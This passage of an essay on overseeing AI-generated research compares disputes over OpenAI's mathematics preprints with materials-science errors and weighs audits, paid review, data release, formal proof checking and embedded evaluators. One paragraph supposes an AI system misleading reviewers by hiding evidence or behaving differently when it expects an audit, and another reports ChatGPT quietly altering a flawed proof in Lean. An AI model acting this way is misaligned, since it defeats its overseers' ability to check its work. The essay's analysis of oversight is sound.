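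Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributes the discovery to an internal audit, but Infobae's November article credits outside experts. If outsiders found it, the optimist gains an example of open release exposing an error within a day. If OpenAI found it, the question is why the company did not run the audit before the release.

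Later checks have found more problems, but few that overturn a result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints (some possibly from other releases) on prominent problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions held after revision. The paper's authors appear to have built the tool, so an independent test would be welcome. In another case they describe, OSVerify found an error in a draft proof after twelve rounds of checks by leading AI models had found none. A developer that repeatedly has its models check their own output may therefore gain less assurance than the number of rounds suggests.

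Novelty has been a problem too. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined some of the most prominent results and found that at least four had close predecessors. One predecessor was a note on GitHub about Borsuk's problem, and another was an AI-written note from December 2025. Standard databases might miss both, much as the ICSD missed some compounds the A-Lab made.

Nobody seems to have checked a random sample. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Sampling could test this informed guess. If 42 per cent of the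 372 results have Lean proofs, about 216 do not. If specialists checked 60 of these at random and found no serious error, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about nine of the 216 had one.

Reading 60 of these papers would be hard work. A mathematician quoted in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Some experts may also refuse to read the papers. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, a group with about 750 members, objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work and urged them to stop working with OpenAI. Whether experts will volunteer, as the optimist assumes, depends partly on whether they think the developer has treated them fairly.

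The release supports the optimist's view that a willing developer can amend its record quickly. It also supports the pessimist's view that much remains unchecked, since more than half of the main results still had no Lean proof seven weeks later.

### Where the comparison with advanced AI breaks down

Some features of the materials disputes probably apply to advanced AI in general. Checking a claim took much more work than producing one. Developers announced their results before outsiders had examined them. The A-Lab's software optimized for a close fit to the X-ray pattern, which was measurable but not quite the same as the correct identification the chemists wanted.

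The errors in these disputes were honest, however. The A-Lab team published the plots that showed how bad its fits were. A person or an AI system that wanted to mislead reviewers would hide such evidence, or produce a convincing fit to the wrong structure. Random audits would still help somewhat against deception, provided the system could not predict which results the auditors would check or behave differently when it expected an audit. Volunteers who look for visible faults would do much worse than random audits. The disputes are therefore evidence of how well experts catch honest mistakes, but they provide little evidence of how well experts would catch deception.

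The critics could also see most of what they needed. Outsiders can't re-analyse some of the most consequential output of AI companies, including code for new models and the results of internal experiments, because the companies don't release it.

The largest difference is in how much harm an error can do. When a journal withdraws a claim about a crystal, the main loss is the time that other chemists have wasted on it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, so withdrawing three of them harmed hardly anyone. But if an AI system deletes the only copy of a hospital's records, or a laboratory releases a microbe because an AI system classified it as harmless, discovering the mistake the next day is hardly better than discovering it after 782 days.

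A simple rule captures the difference. Review should come first when:

chance of error × chance that review catches it × harm nobody can undo > cost of waiting

In an invented example, 5 per cent of claims are wrong, review catches 60 per cent of the errors, and waiting for review costs $10,000 per claim. If an error would cause $100,000 of permanent harm, review prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.60 × $100,000 = $3,000. That is less than the cost of waiting, so it is better to publish and correct later. If the harm would be $1 million, review prevents an expected loss of $30,000, and it is better to wait. For a new kind of AI system, nobody may know the chance of error, but this comparison still shows why correction after the fact suits most scientific claims and few irreversible actions.

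The harm a false claim can do depends on how people use it. A false prediction that a battery material is safe does little damage in a database, but the material could start a fire once a manufacturer puts it in a car. Review should be required before the manufacturer uses the material, which may be years after the prediction is published.

### Five designs for oversight

| Design | Stage it helps most | Effect on the A-Lab case | Main gap |
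|---|---|---|---|
| Required data release | Detection | Raw X-ray data would have saved the critics from tracing plots | Nobody has to look |
| Random audits | Detection | Would have helped only if the audit had picked this paper | Most individual errors remain |
| Paid reviewers | Detection and adjudication | Would probably have found the poor fits, if told to refit the patterns | Cost, and dependence on whoever pays |
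| Formal proof checking | Adjudication | None, because it needs a mathematical statement | Whether the statement is the right one, and new |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Detection and prevention | Could have seen the raw data before publication | The public can't easily check the evaluators |

Required data release takes the least effort of the five. AGMAI, a group of mathematicians who advise AI companies, recommends in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that developers disclose the model, the prompts, the computing cost and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI consulted the group and disclosed that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of the results came with prompts.

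The number of failures matters because each failed attempt could produce a false proof that passes the checks. Suppose that the model produced a plausible but wrong proof whenever it failed, and that OpenAI's checks missed 1 per cent of these. With more than 3,600 failures, about 37 of the 372 published results would be wrong, or one in ten. If the model had attempted only 400 problems and OpenAI had published the same number of results, fewer than one would be wrong on average. The real rate is probably lower than one in ten, because Lean would reject most false proofs and the model may often have reported that it had found no proof. Readers need the number of attempts to make this estimate.

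Random audits would work well with paid reviewers, because an audit needs people who will check dull results as carefully as exciting ones. AGMAI calls for AI companies to fund the work of understanding their results, and for existing nonprofit institutions to decide who receives the money. First Proof, an independent test of AI on research-level mathematics, is a partial example. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that First Proof's second round received money from foundations and unrestricted donations from AI companies, including Anthropic, which did not enter its own model. Paid reviewers could also settle disputes such as the one over MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆.

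Formal proof checking gives the firmest answers, but only to the question that someone has written in the formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and suppose someone wants to prove that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. A bad proof factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) = 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither factor is negative. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write the bad proof in Lean, it quietly used the correct roots and produced a valid proof. The computer had verified the theorem, but the written argument was still wrong.

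Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. At one step, the written proof controls a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function (measures of how it changes), while the closest Lean version needs five. The Lean version assumes more, so it proves less. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A reader can therefore have good reason to trust the theorem without knowing whether the written proof is correct.

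People can also make mistakes when they translate a theorem's statement into formal language. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people had translated by hand and reviewed. When AI models audited them, they found mistakes in 11. Still, checking a statement is much less work than checking a proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites research on another set of AI-written results, in which the statements a human had to audit were a small fraction of the machine-checked proof. In mathematics, this saves more work than any sampling scheme. No comparable method exists for crystals, because a computer can't derive the contents of a powder from axioms.

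Of the five designs, only embedded evaluators can routinely access results a company has not released. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. The evaluators' value will depend on terms that a pledge can leave open, such as whether they choose what to examine and can publish without permission.

OpenAI has already tried something similar. On 26 October 2026, it announced progress on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, and asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof,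 which was still unreleased.

Five people assessed an enormous proof in 15 days, which would have been impossible if they had needed to follow every step. But OpenAI convened the committee itself and announced the result two weeks before the physicists gave their verdict. That order does little harm for a theorem, but if the decision were whether to give an AI system control of a laboratory or a power grid, the evaluators would need to finish first and have the authority to say no. AGMAI's members have no decision-making power at any AI company, and they take no payment for the work. According to AGMAI, OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead.
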